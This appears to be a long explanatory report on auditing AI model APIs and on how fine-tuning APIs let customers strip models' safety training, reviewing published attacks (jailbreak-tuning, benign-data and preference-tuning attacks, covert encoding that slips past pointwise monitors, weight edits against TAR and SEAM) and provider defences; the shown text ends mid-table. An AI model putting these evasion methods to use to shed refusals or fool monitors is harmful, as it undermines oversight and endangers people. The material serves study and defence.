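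An auditor who loses logprobs but can still set the temperature to zero loses little. The text method may work on more endpoints. The 2026 study found near-tied prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched, while only 23% of the endpoints in the 2025 study returned logprobs. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers set the temperature either.

If the weights are public, the auditor can calculate logprobs without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes such a test. The auditor runs the returned text through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each reply is. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the local temperature to cancel the shift. A reply that still looks very unlikely may have come from another model, and too many such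 replies suggest that the provider has substituted one.

In 13 of 16 settings, this test used 200 requests and had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that wrote 10% of the replies. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no chance of detecting it in the settings where the company compared them. This test's false-alarm rate was at most 7% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one setting the test always missed an older version of the same model, so a provider could still use a close enough substitute undetected.

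### How much text has a model memorised?

An auditor can measure memorisation by splitting a passage in two and calculating how likely the model is to follow the first half with exactly the second. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of each correct token's probability given everything before it, so its logprob is the sum of the tokens' logprobs. This probability shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the model writes all 50 correctly only 0.5% of the time. A 50-token continuation of ordinary prose rarely comes close to 0.5% unless the model has memorised it.

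Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used logprobs to look for memorised passages from 200 books in 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

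Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing word for word covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Passages that met the 1% threshold covered only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. An average hides these differences, since only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books counted as memorised.

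The researchers also checked that lucky guesses could not pass the threshold. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. Apart from those, the most likely continuation in one of the novels had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. They then confirmed that high probabilities can lead to actual copying. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it generate the rest, keeping the most likely versions of the text at each step. This recovered nearly all of the book.

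An auditor who sees only text would need far more requests for this kind of survey than one with logprobs. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 overlapping passages, and Cooper and colleagues need one pass through the model for each. With text alone, a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about 1,000 attempts on average to appear once, so checking the whole book would take some 27 million requests. Text is still enough for the most heavily memorised passages, since one with a 50% chance of appearing takes about two attempts.

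Logprobs from a commercial API only partly solve the problem. The auditor needs the probability of a chosen text, but APIs usually return logprobs only for text the model writes. The auditor could supply the passage one token at a time, but this would take 50 requests per passage and would work only if the API let the auditor write the start of the model's reply and returned a logprob for each correct token.

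### Making benchmark scores less noisy

A benchmark score depends partly on which answers the model happens to give. If a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, a single reply scores either 1 or 0. With logprobs, the auditor can record 0.6 instead.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's replies. Scoring each question by the probability of a right answer, instead of by one sampled reply, removes that randomness and cuts the variance by two-thirds. On a test of 300 questions, the standard error, or the typical gap between the measured score and the true one, falls from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7. Without logprobs,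 an auditor would need 900 questions for the same precision with one reply per question.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable but can make the score less precise. In this example, each question scores 1 if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and 0 otherwise. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which raises the standard error back to that of single replies.

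A better substitute is to ask every question several times. Ten replies per question reduce the variance from luck to 1/60 and the total variance to 1/10, close to the 1/12 that logprobs achieve. An auditor without logprobs therefore pays for more replies but loses very little information in this audit.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an auditor with logprobs still has to sample complete replies, because the chance of a right answer depends on the reasoning, which can differ each time. Logprobs are therefore less useful for avoiding repeated sampling now that the leading models reason before they answer.

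### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a model does something once in a million replies, it will do it about a thousand times in a billion, but an ordinary test will almost certainly miss it. The chance of not seeing the behaviour in *n* replies is (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, so an auditor needs about 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

With logprobs, an auditor can calculate the probability of a specified string in one pass through the model, however unlikely the string is. For example, a string of ten tokens with a 25% chance each has a probability of just under one in a million, and the auditor can calculate this without waiting for the model to write the string.

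Most behaviours can be worded in many ways. Suppose an airline wants to know how often its assistant promises refunds that the rules don't allow. The sentence "You will get a full refund" may have a probability of one in a million, but if a thousand other wordings are equally likely, the assistant makes such a promise about once in a thousand replies. The auditor can add up the probabilities of the wordings they think of, but the total is only a minimum for the true rate.

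In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the related problem that the riskiest request may not be in the test set. They calculate the probability of the unwanted output for each of, say, 1,000 requests, then estimate the highest probability among many more. They found that the negative logprob for the riskiest request tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

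Suppose the negative logprob is 16 for the riskiest of 100 requests and 12 for the riskiest of 1,000. It fell by a quarter when the number of requests grew tenfold. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 9 for 10,000 requests and 6.75 for 100,000. The probability therefore rises from one in 9 million to one in 160,000, then to one in 8,000 and one in 850. The actual method fits a line through the ten riskiest requests in the test.

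The researchers used tests of up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In their main misuse experiments, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives a developer false confidence.

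These experiments used the probability of one fixed output. To allow for other wordings, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and check them for a keyword. They then predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. So the forecasting method works without logprobs, but it takes about a million replies, and a keyword is only a rough sign that a reply contains the behaviour.

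The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test, but an attacker who adapts to the model would send different ones. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and used probabilities from its Claude models that customers can't get. An outside auditor would need special access to repeat the version of the experiment that takes less compute.

### Altered values and hidden reasoning

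An auditor who relies on logprobs has to trust the provider to report them honestly. A dishonest provider could recognise audit requests, especially one as unusual as a single "x", and answer them with stored values or with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues call logprobs the strongest check that software alone can offer, but not a sufficient one. They suggest running models in a secure area of the chip that can certify which weights and code it is using. In their test, this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but the provider has to agree to set it up.

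Small errors matter much more in some audits than in others. If every logprob is 0.1 too low, change detection still works, because the earlier and later measurements contain the same error. But if the auditor is estimating the probability of a 50-token passage, the errors add up to 5, and the passage appears about 150 times less likely than it is. Random noise is easier to handle, since averaging 100 requests reduces it tenfold. Averaging fails if the provider returns the same noise whenever the auditor repeats a request.

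An auditor can check the larger probabilities by counting how often each token appears in repeated replies. But checking a probability of one in a million this way would take millions of replies, and logprobs were supposed to make that much sampling unnecessary.

Most APIs also return logprobs for only the top few tokens. Chauvin and colleagues give each missing token the lowest logprob in the list, which works well enough for detecting changes. But for a rare token, the list gives only an upper limit on its probability, and the true value may be thousands of times lower.

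Hidden reasoning is harder to get around. Suppose a model reasons its way to "yes" half the time and to "no" the other half, then states its conclusion with 99.9% probability. An auditor who sees only the answer's logprobs would think the model was almost certain every time, because the API didn't return the reasoning tokens, where the model made its choice. Text methods can fail for the same reason. The search for near-tied prompts did not work at all on two endpoints that hid the reasoning, because it depends on seeing the first token the model writes.

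## How does a fine-tuning API let users remove a model's safety training?

Models refuse harmful requests because their developers train them to, usually in one of the last stages before release. A fine-tuning API lets the customer add another stage of training, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model learned earlier. Customers can therefore undo safety training, either deliberately or by accident.

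### The first attacks, in 2023

OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and researchers soon tested how this affected its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected 330 harmful requests of kinds that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The original model's replies scored 5 on 1.8% of the requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised this to 88.8%. Using 100 examples raised it only slightly further, to 91.8%.

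None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning examples. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), members of the same team infer that fine-tuning uncovered behaviour that the safety training was holding back, rather than teaching the model new behaviour.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of harmless, everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The damage was smaller than with harmful examples, but a customer could cause it by accident. Their example is a company that builds a chatbot for high school students and assumes that the original model's safety training still works.

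Fine-tuning also weakened the safety training of GPT-4, a stronger model. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples in a test arranged with OpenAI. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%, as judged by one of the researchers. They estimated the total cost at under $245, mostly for people's time writing requests. The model remained about as capable as before, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, falling from 82.0% to 81.3%.

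Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened GPT-4's safety training, though not reliably. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues found in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) that training on 100 harmless examples raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 0.8% to 71.2%. A different set of 1,000 harmless examples raised it only to 1.3%.

Their test requests were worded to encourage an answer, but the original GPT-4 still almost never gave one. One of the tuned models gave the most harmful kind of reply to 80.8% of the requests with this encouragement and 3.5% without it, so a safety test that used plain requests would have rated it nearly safe. The choice of requests and wording can also change the untuned model's score. Untuned GPT-3.5 scored 63.7% in this study and 1.8% in the one by Qi and colleagues, although GPT-4 graded the replies on the same scale in both. It is therefore more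 reliable to compare a tuned model with the untuned model in the same study than with a tuned model in another.

### Why a small change weakens refusals everywhere

Removing safety training takes far less effort than adding it. Qi and colleagues point out that developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, while their attack on Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and five updates to the weights. They conclude that safety training changes a model only near the surface. Pelrine and colleagues cite a similar idea from other researchers, who compare fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around the model. On this view, further training on harmless data replaces a wrapper that favours safety with a neutral one.

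A later experiment shows how thin the wrapper can be. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, separated two things that have to happen for a model to stay safe: it has to start its reply with a refusal, and it has to stop there. If *H* is a harmful answer and *R* an opening refusal, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*H* | no *R*) × P(no *R*).

They estimated each part for Llama 3 8B by fixing the first words of its replies to harmful requests.

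| Llama 3 8B | Opens with a refusal | Harmful answer after a refusal | Harmful answer without a refusal | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 91% | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| After an older attack with harmless data | 13% | 3% | 86% | 56% |
| After Kazdan and colleagues' attack | 86% | 65% | 87% | 56% |
| After training on harmful data | 4% | 78% | 97% | 96% |

The untuned model almost always refuses, but if something prevents the opening refusal, it gives a harmful answer 87% of the time, so nearly all of its protection is in the first few words. The older attack changed how often those words appear but not the other two probabilities. The formula predicts 75% harmful answers for that attack, well above the 56% the researchers measured. A model evidently behaves somewhat differently when its opening is forced than when it generates the opening itself, so the columns are more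 useful for understanding the mechanism than as exact probabilities.

Kazdan and colleagues' own attack trains the model to continue its reply after refusing, though it still opens with a refusal most of the time. A provider could defend against the older attack by having the original model write the first few words of each reply, but that defence does little against the newer one.

The thinness of safety training explains why a small change can be enough to remove it, but not why training on some requests affects all the others. That happens only if the model refuses harmless questions through much the same mechanism as harmful ones. The evidence for this comes from preference tuning (DPO), which widens the gap between the logprobs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

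Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 98% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time, and a customer prefers "Sure". The logprobs are −0.02 and −3.91. If training has to widen the gap between them by 3, the logprob of "Sure" can rise by at most 0.02, because logprobs can't exceed zero. Almost all of the change must come from "Sorry", whose probability falls from 2% to 0.1%. The customer would hardly notice, since the model already answered nearly every time.

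Suppose the same model replies to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. If the new weights also shift this gap by 3, the chance of "Sorry" drops to 49%. A shift of 6 reduces that chance to below 5%. So a change that makes almost no visible difference to harmless questions can remove most refusals of harmful ones.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*. The preferred answers were likely before training and stayed likely, while the refusals in the training data became steadily less likely. Refusals of harmful requests also became less likely, even though the training data contained none.

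They also compared the directions in which different kinds of training would push the weights, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Their harmless preference data had a similarity of 0.16 with training the model to answer harmful requests and −0.14 with training it to refuse them. Both similarities are weak, but they mean the preference data would push the weights slightly toward answering harmful requests and away from refusing them. For harmless supervised data, the figures were 0.07 and 0.01. This difference may be why preference data did more damage in their tests.

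A control experiment on GPT-4o supports the same explanation. The attack success rate was 59% when the rejected answers in the training data were refusals and 21% when they were something else. Steering experiments also suggest that refusals share a mechanism, because they can suppress refusal along a single direction in a model's activations.

The most worrying result for ordinary customers is that training a model to stop refusing harmless questions can also make it answer harmful ones. Yoon and colleagues used preference tuning, as a well-meaning developer might, to address the common complaint that models refuse harmless questions which merely sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on 250 such questions fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 11% to 87%. A developer who measured only wrongful refusals would have considered the training a success.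 The fall in wrongful refusals is partly an artefact, because the researchers trained the model on the questions it had got wrong in the same test, but the harmful requests were new to it.

This evidence shows how developers have trained the models that researchers could test. It doesn't prove that refusal has to be thin. Murphy and colleagues, whose attacks on commercial models come next, say they do not fully know why some kinds of training remove refusals much more thoroughly than others.

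### Attacks on newer commercial models

By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, were checking customers' training data, and the attacks from 2023 no longer worked. Three groups then found other attacks that worked.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Its method trains a model to give in to a particular jailbreak prompt, which works better than either fine-tuning or jailbreak prompts alone. The researchers measured this with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The best version of the attack scored near 1 on models from all three companies, while several strong jailbreak prompts scored below 0.6 without fine-tuning.

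Each fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The researchers say that fine-tuning GPT-4.1, then the newest model OpenAI let customers tune, took them ten minutes of work and less than an hour overall. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked kept roughly their original MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-4o and on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. After tuning, GPT-4o answered 57% of the requests, up from 9%, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 72%, up from 1%. The training data contained nothing overtly harmful, and training on it cost about $85. In the final version of the paper, presented at the ICLR conference, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bug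 bounty and that Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

The most recent attack, which is also the cheapest, was reported by Yoon and colleagues in May 2026. They tested all four OpenAI models that supported preference tuning, according to the company's April documentation. They tuned each model on a small amount of harmless preference data, much like what a customer might upload to reduce wrongful refusals. GPT-4o then answered 59% of the HEx-PHI requests and GPT-4.1 answered 70%. Tuning cost about $1.70 for each of these models and $0.30 or less for each of the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1.

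| Date | Study | Model | Type of tuning | Cost | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including GPT-4.1 | Supervised | $50 per job on average | StrongREJECT score, 0 to 1 | 0.8 or more |
| 2025, final version 2026 | Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Supervised, harmless data | About $85 | HEx-PHI success rate | 57%, up from 9% |
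| 2025, final version 2026 | Kazdan and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised, harmless data | About $85 | HEx-PHI success rate | 72%, up from 1% |
| May 2026 | Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Preference, harmless data | About $1.70 | HEx-PHI success rate | 59%, up from 12% |
| May 2026 | Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Preference, harmless data | About $1.70 | HEx-PHI success rate | 70%, up from 7% |

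StrongREJECT averages the quality of a model's replies, with refusals scored as zero, while HEx-PHI counts harmful replies. A StrongREJECT score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a model answered 80% of requests, and it isn't comparable with the HEx-PHI rates. A model that answers every request with middling replies, worth 0.6 each, would score 0.6 on StrongREJECT, and so would a model that refuses 40% of requests and answers the rest perfectly. On HEx-PHI, the first could score 100% and the second 60%.

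Even the two HEx-PHI studies are only roughly comparable. Yoon and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, and averaged five replies per request. On a sample of 288 replies, the judge agreed with two human raters 82% and 81% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other only 76% of the time. With that much disagreement about what counts as harmful, the difference between 57% and 59% on GPT-4o is too small to be meaningful. The rise from around 10% to more than half is far too large to be explained by the choice of judge.

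The costs also understate what it takes to develop an attack, because they cover only the final training job and leave out failed attempts and the expertise needed to design the attack. Once someone has published a method, though, the next person pays little more than the training fee.

A fine-tuning API can help even an attacker who doesn't intend to use the tuned model. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training loss an API returns leaks information about the model's probabilities, and researchers have used it to guide attacks on Google's Gemini models. The best-known example is the 2025 Fun-tuning paper, in which the attacks targeted the untuned model.

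### Does every fine-tunable model have an "evil twin"?

Murphy and colleagues conclude from their results that, until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a company that releases a fine-tunable model is also releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with any malicious purpose.

Murphy and colleagues present strong evidence that a fine-tuned model will answer harmful requests. Models from three companies with different safety training all stopped refusing most of the requests they had refused before tuning, and two other groups got similar results with different methods. But all of these results concern answers to written questions. Murphy and colleagues did not test whether a tuned model would carry out a long harmful task as an agent, which they list as a limitation.

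It is harder to say whether the twin is equally capable. StrongREJECT rewards replies that sound specific and convincing, but doesn't check whether they are correct. MMLU checks correctness, but on harmless exam questions. A model can even score high for harmfulness after tuning has damaged it. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier blog post, describes a tuned version of an open DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness. When the researchers read its replies, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. They had to choose a different version of the attack to preserve the quality of the answers.

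Yoon and colleagues also found mixed results. After their attack, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on school mathematics problems (92%, up from 86%) but lower on a test of following detailed instructions (82%, down from 91%). GPT-4.1's mathematics score held steady, and its instruction-following score fell five points. An attacker therefore keeps most of the model's ability, but perhaps not quite all. No public test can measure how well these models would do at building a weapon because, as Murphy and colleagues note, a test detailed enough to do so could serve as a manual for building one.

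Output filters are another reason to doubt the "evil twin". A tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can read each reply and block harmful ones. According to *Illusory Safety*, a simple filter of this kind would have stopped the group's attacks on closed models, and companies were barely trying to block them. That makes the "evil twin" partly a result of choices that providers made in early 2025. But when Kazdan and colleagues put Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, in front of their tuned open models, the attack still succeeded on 31% to 47% of requests. They suspect that the filter missed these replies because they opened with a refusal. The success rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku come from the live services, so they already reflect any filtering that the companies did at the time.

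The strongest objection is that an attacker may not need the API. Anyone can download an open-weight model and tune it at home, with nobody to inspect the data, filter the replies or close the account. The DeepSeek model in *Illusory Safety* lost its safeguards as readily as the closed ones. A fine-tuning API therefore adds to the danger only to the extent that the best closed model people can tune is more capable than the best open one.

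That difference was real in 2023. Pelrine and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because it was better at many tasks than any other widely available model, so an attacker who fine-tuned it got a more capable model than any they could download. The same is not true of the models in the newer studies. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, on which eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

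| Model | Released | Access to weights | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | Closed | 129 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Closed | 138 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | Open | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 141 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158 |

Six weeks after GPT-4.1 came out, DeepSeek's open model was level with it or slightly ahead, though their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is not certain. By the time Yoon and colleagues published their attack on GPT-4.1, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scored 14 points higher and was free to download. A criminal who wanted the most capable model without refusals would have had little reason to fine-tune GPT-4.1.

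Open models have stayed close to the leaders since then. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends on what one measures and which tests one uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for hacking ability as of October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer figures may be more accurate, because developers can prepare a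 model for a public test, deliberately or not.

As a rough rule, a fine-tuning API gives attackers little ability they couldn't download if the models it offers are at least as old as the lag. Even on the most pessimistic estimate, the lag is about ten months, and GPT-4.1 is almost 20 months old. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered tuning on its newest model, an attacker would gain a lead of about three months in general ability and perhaps six or seven in hacking, unless the provider's filters and checks got in the way. The "evil twin" warning is more useful for deciding whether to offer tuning on the newest models than for describing the fine-tuning services that researchers have attacked so far.

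It is also unclear how well the attacks would work on the newest models. The GPT and Claude models in these studies answer without long written reasoning, whereas the leading models now reason first. In principle, reasoning could help a model recognize a harmful request even after it has lost its tendency to refuse. But the DeepSeek model was a reasoning model and was still vulnerable. Murphy and colleagues also found that in several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

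A fine-tuning API can be more convenient than an open model. Someone who tunes an open model has to find computers that can run it, and Amazon's Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. An API requires only an account and a few dollars, which could matter to someone with little money or skill. But that person would be sending evidence of a crime to a company that can read it, and a smaller open model may be good enough for what they want.

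Qi's group argued in a 2024 brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of open and closed models closer together, so policymakers should worry less about which kind a model is. This is right about refusals, which customers can remove from either kind. But the two still differ because a provider can withdraw a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is now doing, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

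Comparing closed models with open ones is of little use for understanding accidents. A company that accidentally weakens its chatbot's safety training while trying to make it more helpful exposes its users to harm, even if a better model exists elsewhere. This is true whether the original model was open or closed, and however old it was. The company would have to repeat its safety tests after every round of tuning and include requests that push the model to answer, since the tuned GPT-4 that Pelrine and colleagues studied looked almost safe when tested without such requests.

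## Can a provider screen out harmful fine-tuning jobs?

A provider keeps a tuned model on its own servers, so it has several chances to stop a harmful fine-tuning job. It can decide who may use the service, inspect the training data, change how the training works, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it.

| Stage | What the provider can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the customer | Identity, payment details, past violations | The plans of a customer with a clean record; accidents |
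| Checking the data | Harmful text and known attack patterns | Text in code; the combined effect of harmless examples |
| Constraining the training | How each example changes the weights | What the customer will later ask the model to do |
| Testing the tuned model | Replies to the provider's own test requests | Behaviour that needs a trigger the provider doesn't know |
| Monitoring use | The real requests and replies | Hidden meaning in replies that look ordinary |

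### What providers check today

Vetting customers helps a provider identify who is responsible for a fine-tuning job, but it doesn't show what the job will do. An attacker can use a stolen account or a real business, and well-meaning customers who pass vetting can still weaken a model's refusals by accident. Vetting does limit repeat attempts. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to newcomers, which is in effect very strict vetting. In May 2026, Tessl reported that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini and, through Amazon, Anthropic's Claude.

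Microsoft screens fine-tuning data for harmful content before training. If any exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the problem and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that when monitoring finds possible abuse, the company can hold back a reply while it runs more checks, or block an individual user. OpenAI identifies users by labels that its customers attach to their requests. Blocking a user therefore works against someone who misuses a customer's product, but an attacker who is the customer chooses the labels. OpenAI can also cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations, and it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, which addresses attackers of this second kind.

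Automatic data checks are good at finding openly harmful text, which is why the attacks of 2023 stopped working, but they are poor at finding anything else. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation model, a free classifier for harmful text, on eight sets of attack data. The classifier flagged nothing in most of them. One set was 99% ordinary examples from a public collection and 1% adversarial examples. The classifier flagged about a tenth of the public collection, including a musing on why people fear death, and none of the adversarial examples.

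### Why checks on single examples have a limit

A provider could use a better classifier, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that this won't solve the problem as long as the classifier judges one training example or one request at a time. They call such checks pointwise. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

- The provider allows some requests that contain harmful text, because the requests themselves are harmless. A website may need a model to classify threatening posts, for example, or to translate them.
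- The model has several ordinary ways to reply to such a request, and the same variations recur from one request to the next.

If both hold, a customer can train the model to choose among ordinary replies according to a private code. Each training example then pairs a permitted request with a reply that the original model might have given. The choice of reply encodes the harmful information, and a reviewer can't tell from any single example that the choice means anything.

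Suppose every example in a malicious job is exactly as likely to appear in an honest one. Then any check that flags 1% of honest examples, however sophisticated, will also flag 1% of the malicious ones. The provider can catch more only by flagging more honest examples.

Real attacks only approximate this. Davies and colleagues measured how often the original models would have given the replies used in their attacks. One reply took fewer than two attempts on average to produce and another took 128, so a provider that counted replies across a whole dataset might notice that rare ones appeared too often. The argument doesn't rule out this kind of check on many examples. But they also showed that a model can learn to spread each meaning over many different replies, which makes such patterns harder to find.

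Davies and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The tuned model correctly answered nearly all of 100 multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation, and a monitor that looked for anything suspicious blocked fewer than a fifth of the answers. But a choice among four options carries only two bits of information. At that rate, a written answer of 2,000 letters, with nearly five bits per letter, would take several thousand replies. They outline a way to get longer answers but did not test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one. The attack matters more as proof that a provider can't rely on pointwise checks alone.

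The provider partly controls whether the first assumption holds. It could refuse every request that contains harmful text, but that would shut out customers who moderate forums or translate documents. Banning harmful text only from the training data would shut out fewer customers but help less, since a version of the attack trained only on harmless questions still got 69% to 98% of the answers right.

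The argument doesn't cover several defences because they don't judge single texts. Davies and colleagues list using training methods that make a model harder to corrupt, mixing safety examples into the customer's data, testing the tuned model, probing its activations, and checking across many examples. They also mention asking the tuned model whether a request is harmful. They did not try any of these defences against their own attack.

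### Changing the training

The provider runs the training, so it can alter the customer's data or the way the model learns from it. The simplest method is to add examples of the model refusing harmful requests. But too many of these examples make the model refuse harmless requests as well, according to *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the provider drops suspicious examples instead, the customer loses whatever was useful in them.

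Li and colleagues drop individual tokens instead. They train two reference models, a harmful one on harmful answers and a useful one on good examples of the customer's kind of task. The score of each token in the customer's data is its logprob under the harmful model minus its logprob under the useful one. If a token has a 20% chance under the harmful model and 1% under the useful one, its score is ln(0.20) − ln(0.01), or about 3. A token that is equally likely under both models scores zero. They then exclude the highest-scoring tokens from training.

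As in the earlier studies of refusals, Li and colleagues found the most damage in the first few tokens of a reply. When they ignored the first five tokens of every training answer, the model became safer but worse at its task, since those tokens also teach it useful things. Scoring tokens gave a better balance between safety and task performance. But the method needs good reference data for every kind of task and was designed for supervised fine-tuning, where a token's content is what matters. In preference tuning, the damage can come from which of two ordinary answers the customer prefers.

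Other defences prepare the model before customers can fine-tune it. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the model still refuses after them. SEAM arranges the weights so that any training step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general ability, which means a successful attack should leave the attacker with a broken model.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defenses, SEAM and TAR, on small open models. They edited the weights, rather than fine-tuning them, to remove the direction in the activations that produces refusals. On one benchmark, this raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single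 version chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, so TAR held up much better against one version than against all 96.

An API customer can't edit weights, so this attack is a problem for people who publish models, not for fine-tuning services. Kuo and colleagues also tried supplying the first words of the model's reply, which some APIs allow, but this raised the rates on the same benchmark to just 6% and 9%. They cite earlier work that is more relevant to an API, in which minor adjustments to a fine-tuning attack defeated these defences. They attribute the failures to the defences suppressing harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

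The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports its own experiments on open models, in which a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. A provider that strengthens the model before fine-tuning therefore still needs the later checks.

### Agents that audit the finished model

A provider that tests a tuned model on a standard set of harmful requests can miss many attacks, because the model behaves well until it receives a particular instruction, trigger or code. In one of Egler and colleagues' audits, a tuned GPT-3.5 answered 10% of harmful requests when given an ordinary instruction and 84% when given an instruction copied from its training data. The provider has that data and can search it for clues about what to test.

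Egler and colleagues automated this with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read the training data, question both the original and the tuned model, run code, and adapt a standard set of harmful requests to what it finds. It gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five benign jobs, auditing each 20 times, and set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the audits of benign jobs.

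| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
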